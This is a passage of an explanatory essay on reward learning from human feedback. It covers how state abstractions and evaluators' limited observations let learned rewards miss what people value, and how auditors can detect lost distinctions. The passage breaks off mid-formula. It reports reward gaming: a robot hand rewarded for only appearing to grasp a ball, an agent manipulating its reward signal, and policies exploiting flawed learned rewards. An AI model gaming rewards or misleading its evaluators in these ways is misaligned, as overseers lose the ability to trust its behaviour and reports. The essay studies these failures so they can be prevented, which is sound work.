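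Suppose the new model splits "works" into "works on ordinary inputs" and "works on unusual inputs", and the person's feature is the average of the two. The old weight of 0.2 becomes 0.1 on each, so the new model covers the old one. But the new model is not complete if the evaluator always believes that a program works either on all inputs or on none, because the ratings then determine only the sum of the two new weights. They don't determine the new model's value for a program that works on ordinary inputs but fails on unusual ones, although that value was determined in the person's own model. Adding features makes it easier to cover what the person cares about, but the evaluator's beliefs must vary more to determine the weights.

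Lang and Forré suggest getting such features from foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, which already represent many concepts in their internal numbers. Engineers could adapt one to represent what an evaluator would believe after seeing o, fit a weighted sum of its internal numbers to the evaluator's ratings, and apply the same weights to a representation of what actually happened. For the insecure program, the adapted model would have to reproduce the evaluator's mistake about security, while the other representation would have to include the security hole.

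The proposal was purely theoretical, and Lang and Forré call it preliminary. It requires a model that reproduces people's errors faithfully, and the same matrix must translate the model's internal numbers into the person's features in both uses. Nobody appears to have published a direct test since.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) offers some indirect evidence on the first requirement. It tested whether language models can work out what a character believes from what the character was able to see. In its stories, two painters use different colours, and the character sees only one of them at work. Three models with about 3 billion parameters were unreliable. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, was right 87% of the time, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether the visible painter acted last. Three models with 7 billion parameters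 solved the task in either order, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors.

So even fairly small models can keep a character's belief separate from the facts when a story spells out who saw what. An evaluator who skims 400 lines of code and misses a security hole is harder to simulate, because the hole was in plain view and the model would have to predict what people look at but fail to understand. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model's internal numbers contain the features people care about in a form that a weighted sum can use.

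### When an agent replaces its concepts

Lang and Forré's theory treats the person's ontology as fixed. A related problem arises when a system's own ontology changes. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may refer to things the new model doesn't contain, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, so the agent can't determine which states meet its goal.

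Defining the goal by the agent's sensor readings avoids such crises, because the readings stay the same whatever model the agent uses to explain them. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and the agent may manipulate a reward signal that only stands in for those changes. The robot hand illustrates the danger, since a goal defined by the camera picture is met as soon as the picture looks right.

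His alternative is to translate the goal. He looks for a function φ that gives, for each state in the new model, a probability for each state in the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by those probabilities. To choose φ, he also defines a translation in the other direction. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates back, it should get nearly the same answer as it would by using the new model directly. The same should hold in reverse, and the two models should give matching predictions of what the sensors will show. This extends bisimulation to states from different models.

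He tried it on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places and then discovers that it has five. It can tell only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, found several solutions, and the best one was this:

| Place in the new model | Place in the old model |
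|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The right-hand end keeps its utility of 1 and every other place gets 0, as most people would expect. The result would have been less clear for a goal in the middle. If the agent had wanted to stand at the old place 2, the new place 2 would have a utility of 1 and place 3 about 0.5, although nobody decided that standing in the middle was half as good.

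De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and he wrote the paper to open the question. Translation also can't add anything to the original goal. His φ is itself a state abstraction, with probabilities in place of definite groups. For example, a coffee robot's old model might have one state for "over the desk", while its new model distinguishes bare desks from desks with laptops. If both new states translate into the old one, they get the same utility, and the harmful merge remains despite the better model. Someone still has to look at the new distinction and decide whether it matters, because the translation can't.

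### Values about things nobody observes

People have the same difficulty with their own models of the world, and Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) argues that this makes it hard even to say what a system that learns human values should learn. The post treats a person as an agent that makes decisions using a model of the world. Most variables in that model are latent, meaning that the person infers them without ever observing them directly. For example, people sense light and infer trees and other people's happiness from it. They care about the trees and the happiness, not the patterns of light, so their values are functions of latent variables.

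They also care about the real state of these things, not their own estimates of it. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. Some of the worlds include a genocide in a remote country. The person ranks such a world lower if the pictures include news of mass graves, but otherwise doesn't notice the genocide. The AI may conclude that the person wants to keep genocides out of the news. It has learned how good each world looks, which is Lang and colleagues' G_obs again.

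Asking the person to rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures doesn't solve the problem. People can't work out all the consequences of an action and may be wrong about them. Some actions don't fit their concepts at all, as genetic engineering might not have fitted a premodern thinker's.

Wentworth raises a more fundamental difficulty, which is that a latent variable in a person's model of the world may not correspond to anything real. Someone may want ghosts to actually be happy, not just to imagine that they are. If there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what would satisfy this wish. An AI that uses the person's model will make bad predictions, but a more accurate model may not include what the person cares about.

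Lang and Forré's theory helps separate these cases. A stranger's happiness varies between outcomes, but it may never enter the evaluator's beliefs about anything they rate. If it doesn't, the belief model is incomplete and the weight on that feature stays unknown. With ghosts, the difficulty is in λ, because using it means assuming there is a fact about how strongly each feature is present. If the ghost feature were set to 0 in every outcome, a learner with the right belief model would discount the part of a rating that came from a belief in contented ghosts, but the person might not accept that solution.

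Wentworth partly answers the problem himself. Some latent variables seem to correspond to something in the world. The concept "tree" picks out a pattern that occurs in many places. Examining one tree helps to predict what others are like, so even an alien or an AI with a very different model could recognise the pattern. If most human concerns are like this, ghosts are an exception and translation will often be possible.

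Finding the right concept inside an AI system would not be enough, because the training signal also has to distinguish that concept from its imitations. Everyone involved with the robot hand understood what it means to grasp a ball, and a simulator can represent grasping exactly. But the votes rewarded the hand for looking like it was grasping the ball from the evaluators' angle.

Others object to the assumption that a person has a single set of values that ranks all possible worlds. Real preferences are probably incomplete, and people may be unable to compare some outcomes. This objection is plausible, but a person who ranks only some outcomes still ranks them by trees, happiness and perhaps ghosts, so the learner has to translate the same variables.

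A more practical reply is that what to do with a broken concept depends on the person's preferences, so engineers shouldn't look for one correct translation to impose on everybody. Someone who stops believing in ghosts might stop caring about what ghosts want, or might decide to respect the wishes of the dead. Part of the philosophical problem then becomes a matter of asking the person for more feedback. This works only if the person can understand the new model well enough to answer, which becomes harder as the system's concepts move further from human ones.

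The problem may be less general than it appears. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), a follow-up by another writer, describes it as a cluster of related problems and notes that the framing assumes the AI learns or is given human values. Wentworth also makes an exception for systems that only imitate people, though they have other faults. A coffee robot needs a concept of a laptop that matches its owner's closely enough, and an owner who can see where the mug is, but it doesn't need a theory of everything the owner values.

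## Would keeping every distinction solve the problem?

An engineer could avoid merging states by defining the reward over the raw camera image, or over the richest embedding available. The teaching risk would then be zero, and the reward could depend on anything visible in the image. But evaluators would have to give feedback about many more differences, and the learner could mistake many more accidental patterns for things people want. It would also expose disagreements between evaluators that a coarser description hides.

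### What a distinction costs

Suppose a description consists of n yes-or-no features, such as whether the cup is open and whether a laptop lies under it. There are 2ⁿ possible descriptions. If people might rank them in any order, the learner has (2ⁿ)! orders to choose from. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* that a comparison gives at most one bit of information, so at best it rules out half of the remaining orders. In the worst case, finding the right order takes at least log₂((2ⁿ)!) comparisons, even if nobody makes a mistake.

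| Yes-or-no features | Descriptions | Comparisons needed for an arbitrary ranking | Weights in a weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 8,800 | 10 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 19.5 million | 20 |

Keeping every distinction among ten two-valued features would take nearly ten times the 900 comparisons that taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, and an eleventh feature would more than double the number of comparisons needed. A black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 such features.

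Real learners need far less evidence because assumptions about what people want supply most of the answer. A weighted sum of 20 features has only 20 weights. If the laptop matters to the owner only when the cup is open, the sum needs an extra term for that pair, and 20 features have 190 pairs. A neural network roughly assumes that similar inputs deserve similar rewards. Merging two states is the strongest assumption, because it fixes the difference between their rewards at zero without asking anyone. An engineer who keeps the states separate needs either evidence about that difference or another assumption.

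### Extra features that mislead the reward

When feedback is limited, several features may explain the same choices equally well. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested how often the learner picks the wrong features. They used three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target with a two-jointed arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching a person's itch. They generated the preferences from a known true reward, so they could check the learned reward against it. They compared all 52,326 possible pairs of 324 recorded runs, then trained a policy on the learned reward.

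| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success, policy trained on learned reward | Success, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort the arm uses. The learner received five numbers describing these, plus eight distractors: the sines and cosines of the two joint angles, the joints' speeds, and the target's coordinates. In the recorded trips, speed was slightly correlated with reward, so the learned reward included a small bonus for speed. A policy trained on this learned reward spun the arm far faster than in any recorded trip to collect the bonus. It scored 45.0 on the learned reward but −42.7 on the true reward, while a policy trained on the true reward scored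 3.4 and −5.6.

When Tien and colleagues removed all eight distractors, the arm's performance improved drastically, and it declined almost linearly with the number they left in. More data helped less. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success from 4% to 10% in reaching and from 0% to 1.3% in scratching, although in feeding it rose from 6% to 60%.

Deleting distractors doesn't always work, and it made no difference in the feeding task. The misleading feature there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the true reward needs. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached from the front, so the learned reward was higher for moving towards the back of the head instead of for getting close to the mouth. The policy moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

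Deleting a feature that matters can be much worse. In a separate feeding test, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0% when the researchers hid information about the food from the reward model. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without this information, so a description can be detailed enough for acting well but too coarse for learning what people want.

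The scratching task shows that separating states isn't enough either. The inputs contained everything needed to work out whether the robot had scratched the itch, but the learner never combined them successfully. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added a feature that recorded a successful scratch. This feature made an existing difference easier to use, without separating any states that the old description had merged.

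### Later tests of the same problem

Hwang and colleagues tested richer input more directly. A simulated arm had to handle the larger of two cubes, and in each training task the larger cube always had the same colour. The researchers then swapped the colours. They trained one set of reward models on a list of numbers describing the scene and another on camera images. The table gives the models' accuracy in picking the better of two trips:

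| Task | Numbers, usual colours | Numbers, swapped colours | Images, usual colours | Images, swapped colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 98% | 54% | 83% | 17% |
| Push | 100% | 99% | 100% | 61% |
| Place | 100% | 83% | 98% | 46% |
| Pull | 100% | 87% | 100% | 5% |

An accuracy of 5% means the model nearly always favoured the wrong cube, so it had learned colour instead of size. More varied training helped. When one model learned all four tasks from images, with the larger cube red in some tasks and blue in others, its accuracy with swapped colours rose to 53% for picking up and 59% for pulling.

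Their main remedy is to ask for a reason with each choice, such as "the cube is larger". The method splits the embedding of a trip into a part that points in the same direction as the reason's embedding and a remainder, then trains the model to account for the choice using only the first part. With numerical input and two training tasks, this raised accuracy on the pick-up task with swapped colours from 60% to 82%, and doubling the comparisons to 2,000 per task raised it to 91%. Methods without this split improved only slightly between 200 and 2,000 comparisons. All the reasons came from a program, and real people's reasons may be vaguer or wrong. The embedding can still include colour, but the evaluator has said which difference counts, much as an engineer does by writing a feature list.

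Better questions can also separate features that usually occur together. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) describes a test in which an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms when it stops. If every recorded agent stops at the goal, calm water predicts success, and the learner may reward standing still anywhere. The researchers chose which trips to compare by how much the learner would gain from the answers, and sorted the trips into a full ranking. In a version with lava to avoid, the average return rose from 8.7 to 17.7. They ran each method only five times and call the statistical evidence not particularly strong.

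Chatbots have a similar problem because reward models often favour longer responses. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, subtracted a length penalty from the reward while training a small chatbot. With the largest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (word pieces). But the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, neither changed. A likely reason is that expressing doubt takes extra words. Correcting for one misleading feature can therefore make another more harmful. Lamparth and colleagues add that preference data alone can't fully show which features are misleading, so somebody has to judge.

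Another approach divides the embedding into a part that should determine the reward and a part that shouldn't. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that this made rewards less sensitive to length. When the researchers planted flattering phrases in the training data, accuracy fell by less than two points on average.

Richer input can also help. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave a reward model the chatbot's internal numbers for each response as well as the text. The resulting chatbot's win rate rose by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points on a standard dialogue test and by 6.3 on summaries. Their reward model also kept learning as the chatbot changed, so the extra input may not account for all of the improvement.

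### When the evaluators disagree

More data and better questions can deal with misleading features, but not with evaluators who want different things. The paper by Dong and colleagues that supplied the earlier example of a forced even split also analyses this problem. For two responses to the same prompt, let p be the share of evaluators' choices that favour the first. The reward model predicts this share as q, which depends on the difference between its two rewards. The usual training loss is lowest when q = p for every pair, and the excess loss is the amount by which a model exceeds that minimum. It splits exactly into two parts:

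excess loss = E[KL(p ‖ p_φ)] + E[KL(p_φ ‖ q)].

E is the average over pairs of responses. KL measures the extra loss from predicting b when the true share is a:

KL(a ‖ b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

It is zero when a = b. The middle quantity, p_φ, is the average of p over all pairs that have the same two descriptions. The first term, the *embedding loss*, is the loss from φ merging pairs with different values of p. The second term, the *agreement cost*, is the remaining gap between those averages and what a single score per response can predict.

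For example, three people rank three responses. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Each always picks the response they rank higher. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Every person is consistent, but the pooled preferences form a loop, known as a Condorcet cycle.

Suppose two yes-or-no features describe the responses, with A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1). If φ keeps only the first feature, it merges A and C. The predicted split between them must then be even, as in the earlier example, although A beats C only 1/3 of the time. A beats B 2/3 of the time and C beats B 1/3 of the time, so the merged pair beats B half the time on average, and every prediction is 1/2.

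If φ keeps both features, all three responses can have different rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, predicting 2/3 requires a reward difference of ln 2, or about 0.69. So A would have to score 0.69 more than B, B 0.69 more than C, and C 0.69 more than A. These differences would add up to 2.08, but they must add up to zero because each response's reward is added once and subtracted once. The best compromise gives all three the same reward and again predicts 1/2 for every pair.

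| Description | Embedding loss per pair | Agreement cost per pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both features | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The second feature moves the whole loss from one column to the other, but the total and the predictions stay the same.

### Is there a best level of detail?

Dong and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff and conclude that the richest description can be worse than an intermediate one. Their main theorem gives a minimum for the excess loss:

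excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2) × P.

Here e is the average squared difference between p and p_φ, and P is the share of triples of responses that form a cycle, with less weight on cycles that contain a very one-sided split. A cycle counts only if each of its majorities exceeds one half by at least a chosen margin δ. The reward difference corresponding to that margin is ℓ = ln((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)). The theorem applies to rewards whose predictions are no more extreme than the averages they are fitted to.

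If a finer description contains everything in a coarser one, the scoring function can ignore the additions, so any reward available before is still available. With unlimited data and perfect fitting, the lowest possible total loss therefore can't rise as φ becomes finer. Over the same change, e can't rise and a lower bound on P can't fall, but the opposite movement of these two minimums doesn't show that the total loss is lowest at some intermediate φ.

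The experiments often show such a best point. The researchers used artificial evaluators with partly cyclic preferences and three sets of real judgements: ratings of jokes (Jester), rankings of sushi (Sushi) and comparisons of chatbot conversations (MT-Bench). For the real data, they used ready-made language encoders to turn each item into an embedding, then varied how many dimensions the reward could use. As dimensions were added, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number.

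If the longer descriptions contained the shorter ones, imperfect fitting must explain this. The explicit rewards came from gradient descent with shrinking steps, which may have stopped short of the best fit when there were many groups. In other runs, the researchers took the rewards implied by an already trained chatbot and averaged them within each group, without refitting them to the preferences. Engineers never fit rewards perfectly either, so a moderate level of detail may still work best in practice. But that would be a reason to improve the fitting or collect more data, and wouldn't show that a distinction is harmful in itself.

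Training the encoder and the scoring function together may not find the best level. Dong and colleagues study repeated rounds in which high-reward responses become more common in the next round's data. The embedding loss can grow if the encoder is least accurate on pairs with high rewards, because those pairs make up more of the data each round. The process settles only when all the remaining responses have the same reward, so the reward no longer ranks them. In ten rounds with artificial evaluators, the total excess loss increased. These results depend on the changing data. On a fixed set of comparisons, joint training is designed to minimize total loss, though it may not reach the minimum.

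### Pooling is the source of the agreement cost

Using only the first feature brings the agreement cost to zero, but the three people still disagree. This feature alone merges A and C, and none of their rankings fits that description. With both features and a separate reward for each person, all three rankings fit perfectly. Merging responses therefore hides the disagreement and removes the distinction needed to serve any of the three people fully.

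*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that if the learner sees all pairs equally often, a pooled reward ranks each response by its Borda count, the average probability that people prefer it to another response. In the three-person example, A wins 2/3 of the time against B and 1/3 against C, for an average of 1/2. B and C also average 1/2, so all three get the same reward.

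The Borda count measures how often people prefer something, not how strongly. The same paper describes a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Suppose including this information lowers the answer's value by 1 point for each of the 80% of users who don't want it and raises it by 10 points for each of the other 20%. The average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points per user, so the chatbot should include it. But 80% of users prefer the answer without it, so the pooled reward favours leaving it out.

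No embedding of the response could fix this, because the missing information is the user's income, which isn't part of the response. A state abstraction that kept every distinction would also have to distinguish between people.

### Scores that keep the disagreement

One alternative is to predict a range of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such a model on data in which some evaluators judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. A detailed answer to a dangerous request rates well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, so the model predicts a wide range for it. Penalising wide ranges made the model much less likely to favour the harmful answers that users obtain by tricking a chatbot.

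Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, represent the range by a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation. Comparisons alone can't determine the two, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore also ask whether a response passes a low and a high standard of quality. If the standards are set at 0 and 1, and the response passes the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation about 1. The method improved reward models on four datasets where people disagree. However, the researchers took the answers to these questions from other reward models and language-model judges, so the answers won't reflect differences that those models miss.

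Bell curves also can't represent the three-person cycle, because the response with the higher mean always wins more than half the time and the means can't form a cycle. Bell curves are also a poor fit for a response that half the evaluators love and half hate. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that disagreement often takes this form, and its more flexible model produces scores with several peaks more often when people disagree strongly.

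A range shows that people disagree but not who wants what. Personal or group rewards keep that information, as in the robot system described earlier, where all groups of users share an encoder but each group has its own scoring function. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns a small set of basic reward functions and gives each evaluator their own weights on them. Three basic functions, one for each ranking, would be enough to fit everyone in the example. Personal or group rewards require recording who made each choice and collecting enough choices from each person or group, which again increases the amount of data needed.

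Some disagreement is also just error. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of people who labelled posts as hateful or merely offensive, warns that when two of three people agree, the third may have different standards or may have misread the post. A system that treats every mistake as a personal value would learn noise, while one that takes the majority label would discard real differences. Asking the same person to label the post again would help distinguish mistakes from different standards.

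Even if each person's reward model is accurate, someone still has to decide how to combine them when one action affects everybody. A chatbot can answer each of the three people differently, but a robot in their shared office can take only one route across the desk. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* treats the personal reward models as potential jurors, so the system's designers still have to decide which models sit on the jury and how to count their votes.

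## How can an auditor find distinctions that were lost?

Almost every practical state abstraction merges some states, so an auditor has to check whether the merges are harmful. The auditor looks for two states, s₁ and s₂, that people value differently even though φ(s₁) = φ(s₂). Warning signs can also appear without an audit, such as when a robot has low confidence in every explanation of a correction, or when two demonstrations differ but have the same description. But these signs appear only if someone's feedback happens to involve the lost distinction.

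Developers usually check a learned reward by its accuracy on feedback held out from training. Suppose the coffee robot's owner has judged 2,000 held-out comparisons, and in two of them the trips differ only in whether a laptop lies under the mug. The reward is the same for both trips in each pair, so guessing gets one of the two comparisons right on average. If the reward gets everything else right, its accuracy is 99.95%. If the owner also answers carelessly 5% of the time, about 100 other comparisons will look like errors, and nobody will notice one more. Accuracy also gives every comparison equal weight, whether the wrong choice wastes a few seconds or ruins a laptop.

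A correct ranking can hide a merge. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reward model that scores a short, correct answer to a question about mitochondria 1.23 and a long, wrong one −0.92. The model would also rank this pair correctly if it responded only to length and gave correct and incorrect answers of equal length the same score.

### Recovering a person's features from the system's

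If an auditor can list the features a person cares about, the simplest test is to try to compute them from the system's description. In their 2024 paper on aligning representations, Bobu and colleagues turn this into a score. Write φ_R for the robot's description of a state and φ_H for the person's. The alignment score is

ψ = −(smallest possible sum over states of ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖²) − λ × (number of features in φ_R).

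The matrix F computes each of the person's features as a weighted sum of the robot's, and the first term is the error of the best such matrix. The second term is a penalty of λ for each robot feature, because irrelevant features make the misleading correlations described earlier more likely. The auditor needs the person's features and the robot's features for the same sample of states, which usually means asking people to label the states.

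Suppose the owner cares about two things, whether the mug is tilted and whether it is over a laptop, each coded as 1 for yes and −1 for no. If the robot's description contains only the tilt, a weighted sum recovers the tilt perfectly, but its best prediction for the laptop is always 0, which leaves an error of 1 in each of the four possible states. With a penalty of λ = 0.1 per feature, the score is −4 − 0.1 = −4.1. Adding the laptop feature raises it to −0.2. But a description with both features and 40 irrelevant ones scores −4.2, which is worse than the tilt-only description. An auditor looking for lost distinctions should therefore report the recovery error separately from the penalty, and for one feature at a time.

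For rare features, the share of variance explained (R²) shows a lost distinction more clearly than average squared error does. If 1% of desks have laptops and the coding is 1 and 0, predicting 0.01 for every desk gives an average squared error of only about 0.01. But R² is 0, which means the description doesn't help predict which desks have laptops.

A description can score low even when it keeps states distinct, because F can only take weighted sums. For example, a camera image may show the laptop plainly, although no weighted sum of its pixels picks out laptops wherever they lie. Bobu and colleagues restrict F this way because a more flexible function would need many more labels. A description can also score high while missing something that matters, because the score only covers concerns that someone put into φ_H.

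Few researchers have measured anything like this score on robots. In one comparison that Bobu and colleagues review, features that a person taught the robot one at a time had a third of the alignment error of the raw input. This advantage disappeared when the learned features were noisy.

Auditors can use probes to run nearly the same test on language models. Huo and colleagues froze open reward models, most with 2 to 13 billion parameters, and trained a linear classifier on each model's embeddings to predict six qualities, including harmlessness and correctness. A linear test suits these models because many of them compute the reward as a weighted sum of the embedding. Accuracy at telling harmful from harmless responses ranged from 54.5% to 90.9% across models, and no model ranked high on all six qualities.

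The lowest figure may mean that the probe found nothing. Two unrelated models had exactly 54.5%, and one of them, RM-Gemma-2B, had 45.5% on a harder version with three labels. The two numbers add up to 100%, as they would if the probe gave the same answer to every question in each version. If so, either this model's embedding had lost the distinction or the probe had failed to train. Even a good probe result doesn't show that the reward uses the distinction, because a reward can ignore information that its embedding contains.

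*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open language models, with up to 235 billion parameters, on ten moral categories such as care, harm, fairness and cheating. In the best model, a linear probe explained 26% of the variance in people's judgements across all the categories, and 34% for care and harm. Each judgement came from a single annotator, so some of the unexplained variance may be noise that no description could predict. Training four of the models on preferences made their stated moral judgements more accurate but hardly changed the similarities between their internal representations of different actions. The study didn't test reward models, but developers often build them from language models.

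### Splitting a group when the returns differ

An auditor who has a log of outcomes can let the data choose the distinctions. McCallum's utile distinction test, which *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory* introduced in 1993, splits a state only if the split helps to predict return. McCallum (1996), in *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning*, builds a whole description this way with an algorithm called U-Tree:

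1. Put every situation into one group, and keep a log of all observations, actions and rewards.
2. Try splitting each group by one feature, either its current value or its value a few steps earlier.
3. Compare the returns that followed in the two parts with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.
4. Keep the split if the difference is statistically significant, and then try to split the new groups.

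McCallum tried it on a simulated highway where the agent weaves through slower and faster trucks. The agent loses 10 points for scraping a truck and 1 point whenever a truck behind it honks, and otherwise gains 0.1. The environment has over 21,000 states, but the finished description had only 143 groups. The agent drove better than a policy an expert had spent two hours writing.

The test can detect rare differences if they are large. Suppose the coffee robot's log contains 100 desk crossings. The owner rated 97 of them +1 and three −10, and those three were the only ones with laptops. If laptops made no difference to the ratings, the chance of this match would be 1 in 161,700. The auditor needs only three examples, but the log has to record where the laptops were.

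The ratings also have to come from the owner. If they came from a reward learned over merged states, this test could not detect the merge, and neither could the bisimulation distances in Kemertas and Jepson's *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* (2022). In McCallum's task, for example, a truck's colour has no effect on the reward, so the test would give no grounds for splitting states by colour, even if a passenger wanted the car to give way to red trucks because they might be fire engines.

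A log also covers only what the agent has tried. McCallum's dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning with Selective Perception and Hidden State*, points out that deliberate exploration is difficult here because an agent can't recognise two places as different until it has drawn the distinction between them.

### Inputs that match inside the network

An auditor can use metamers to look for merges without a list of features or a log. In research on human perception, where the word comes from, metamers are stimuli that differ physically but look or sound the same, such as two mixtures of light with the same apparent colour. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for neural networks and showed them to people.

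An auditor can show a network an ordinary picture and record its internal numbers at one stage, then start from random noise and adjust it step by step until it produces almost the same numbers. Once two inputs match at a stage, later stages can't recover the difference, so the network should give both the same label. If people don't recognise the new picture as the same kind of object, the network has merged things that people keep apart.

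In each experiment, about 20 people sorted metamers made from ten image-recognition networks into 16 categories. People often recognised the objects in metamers made from the early stages of a network. For the latest stages, their accuracy was close to chance (about 6%), and many of the pictures looked like noise. Two speech networks gave similar results when people had to pick the spoken word from 793 possibilities. Metamers from networks trained without labels were no easier to recognise. Training networks on small, deliberately misleading changes to the input made their metamers easier to recognise, but people still recognised them less well than ordinary pictures.

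To apply this to a robot's image encoder, an auditor could start with a picture of a mug over a laptop and adjust it until its embedding matched that of a mug over a bare desk. If the laptop were still visible, the encoder would have merged two scenes that the owner values differently. The auditor needs full access to the network, and a failed search doesn't prove that no such picture exists. A successful search may produce a picture that no camera would take, so someone still has to check whether the encoder also merges ordinary scenes. The search is harder for chatbots because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts. Nobody appears to have published metamers of a reward model.

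Feather and colleagues also found that other networks' ability to recognise a metamer predicted people's ability well. Much of the merging was therefore specific to one network, so an auditor could use a second encoder to pick out suspicious pairs before asking people.

Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, reverse the search and look for what people merge, or treat as the same. Their program changes a picture along directions taken from a neural network, asks a person whether the change is visible, and uses the answer to adjust the next picture. The network only supplies the directions, so its own merges don't determine where people's limits lie. People can see many differences they don't care about, such as the difference between an oak and a pine, so a reward audit would have to ask whether the change matters. Kamao and colleagues write that the method can use answers to any kind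 of question if the program generates the pictures quickly enough.

### A driver's test for rewards

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, ask how few questions a person needs to check a robot's values. They compare their method to a driver's test, since the same short list of questions should work for any robot. The person's reward and the robot's are both weighted sums of the same features. For a question about two trips, the robot with weights w′ gives the right answer if

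w′ · (Φ(better trip) − Φ(worse trip)) > 0,

where Φ is a trip's feature totals and the person decides which trip is better. The test drops any question whose answer follows from the others.

For the coffee robot, let the features be laptop crossings and metres travelled. When a laptop is on the desk, the owner prefers the detour to the straight route. The detour's totals are (0, 1.1) and the straight route's are (1, 0.8), so the difference is (−1, 0.3). When the desk is empty, the owner prefers the straight route, and the difference is (0, −0.3). A robot with weights of (−0.2, −1) scores 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 on the first question and fails. A robot with weights of (−3, −1) scores 2.7 on the first question and 0.3 on the second, so it passes. Its weights needn't equal the owner's, because any robot that passes both questions makes the owner's choices in both situations.

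Brown and colleagues prove that tests of this kind can be exact if the robot is rational and shares the person's features. In a simulated driving task with an artificial person, the best tests classified every reward correctly, and one used just six questions selected from 100 preferences. In a pilot study, a test built from real people's preferences was 72% accurate.

The researchers call the shared features their biggest assumption. If those features leave out laptop crossings, the two questions require opposite weights on length, so no robot could pass. An auditor who notices this has good evidence that a feature is missing. But the mirror-image trips described earlier, one over a laptop and one over bare wood, have equal feature totals, so the left side of the inequality is 0 for every robot. One version of the method keeps only questions where the estimated values of the two trips differ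 by at least a set amount, so it would discard the one question that could expose the omission.

Brown and colleagues reply that robots can now detect missing features and ask about them, and that even an approximate list of features can produce a useful test. They also prove that two questions are enough to check a robot across infinitely many environments, even if the reward isn't a weighted sum of known features. But the tester must be able to build any environment, read the robot's whole policy in it, and assign a reward to every state.

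Comparing two learned rewards has the same weakness. If both use the same abstraction, they can agree on every state and still both omit the laptop. Some developers train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning, but models that share one frozen encoder all predict a tie between states that the encoder merges. A second reward can expose the merge only if it uses a different abstraction.

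### Auditing the mug robot

The most direct audit is to show people merged states and ask whether they care about the difference. The coffee robot's description again contains only mug angle and path length. The auditor records the robot's trips with cameras that cover the whole desk, so that the owner can see differences the description leaves out. The auditor then randomly picks pairs of trips whose descriptions match, perhaps to within one degree and one centimetre, since exact matches are rare. The owner watches both recordings in each pair and says whether it matters which trip happened.

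Suppose the owner sees 300 pairs and minds none of the differences. If a share p of all such pairs were harmful, the chance of finding none would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰,

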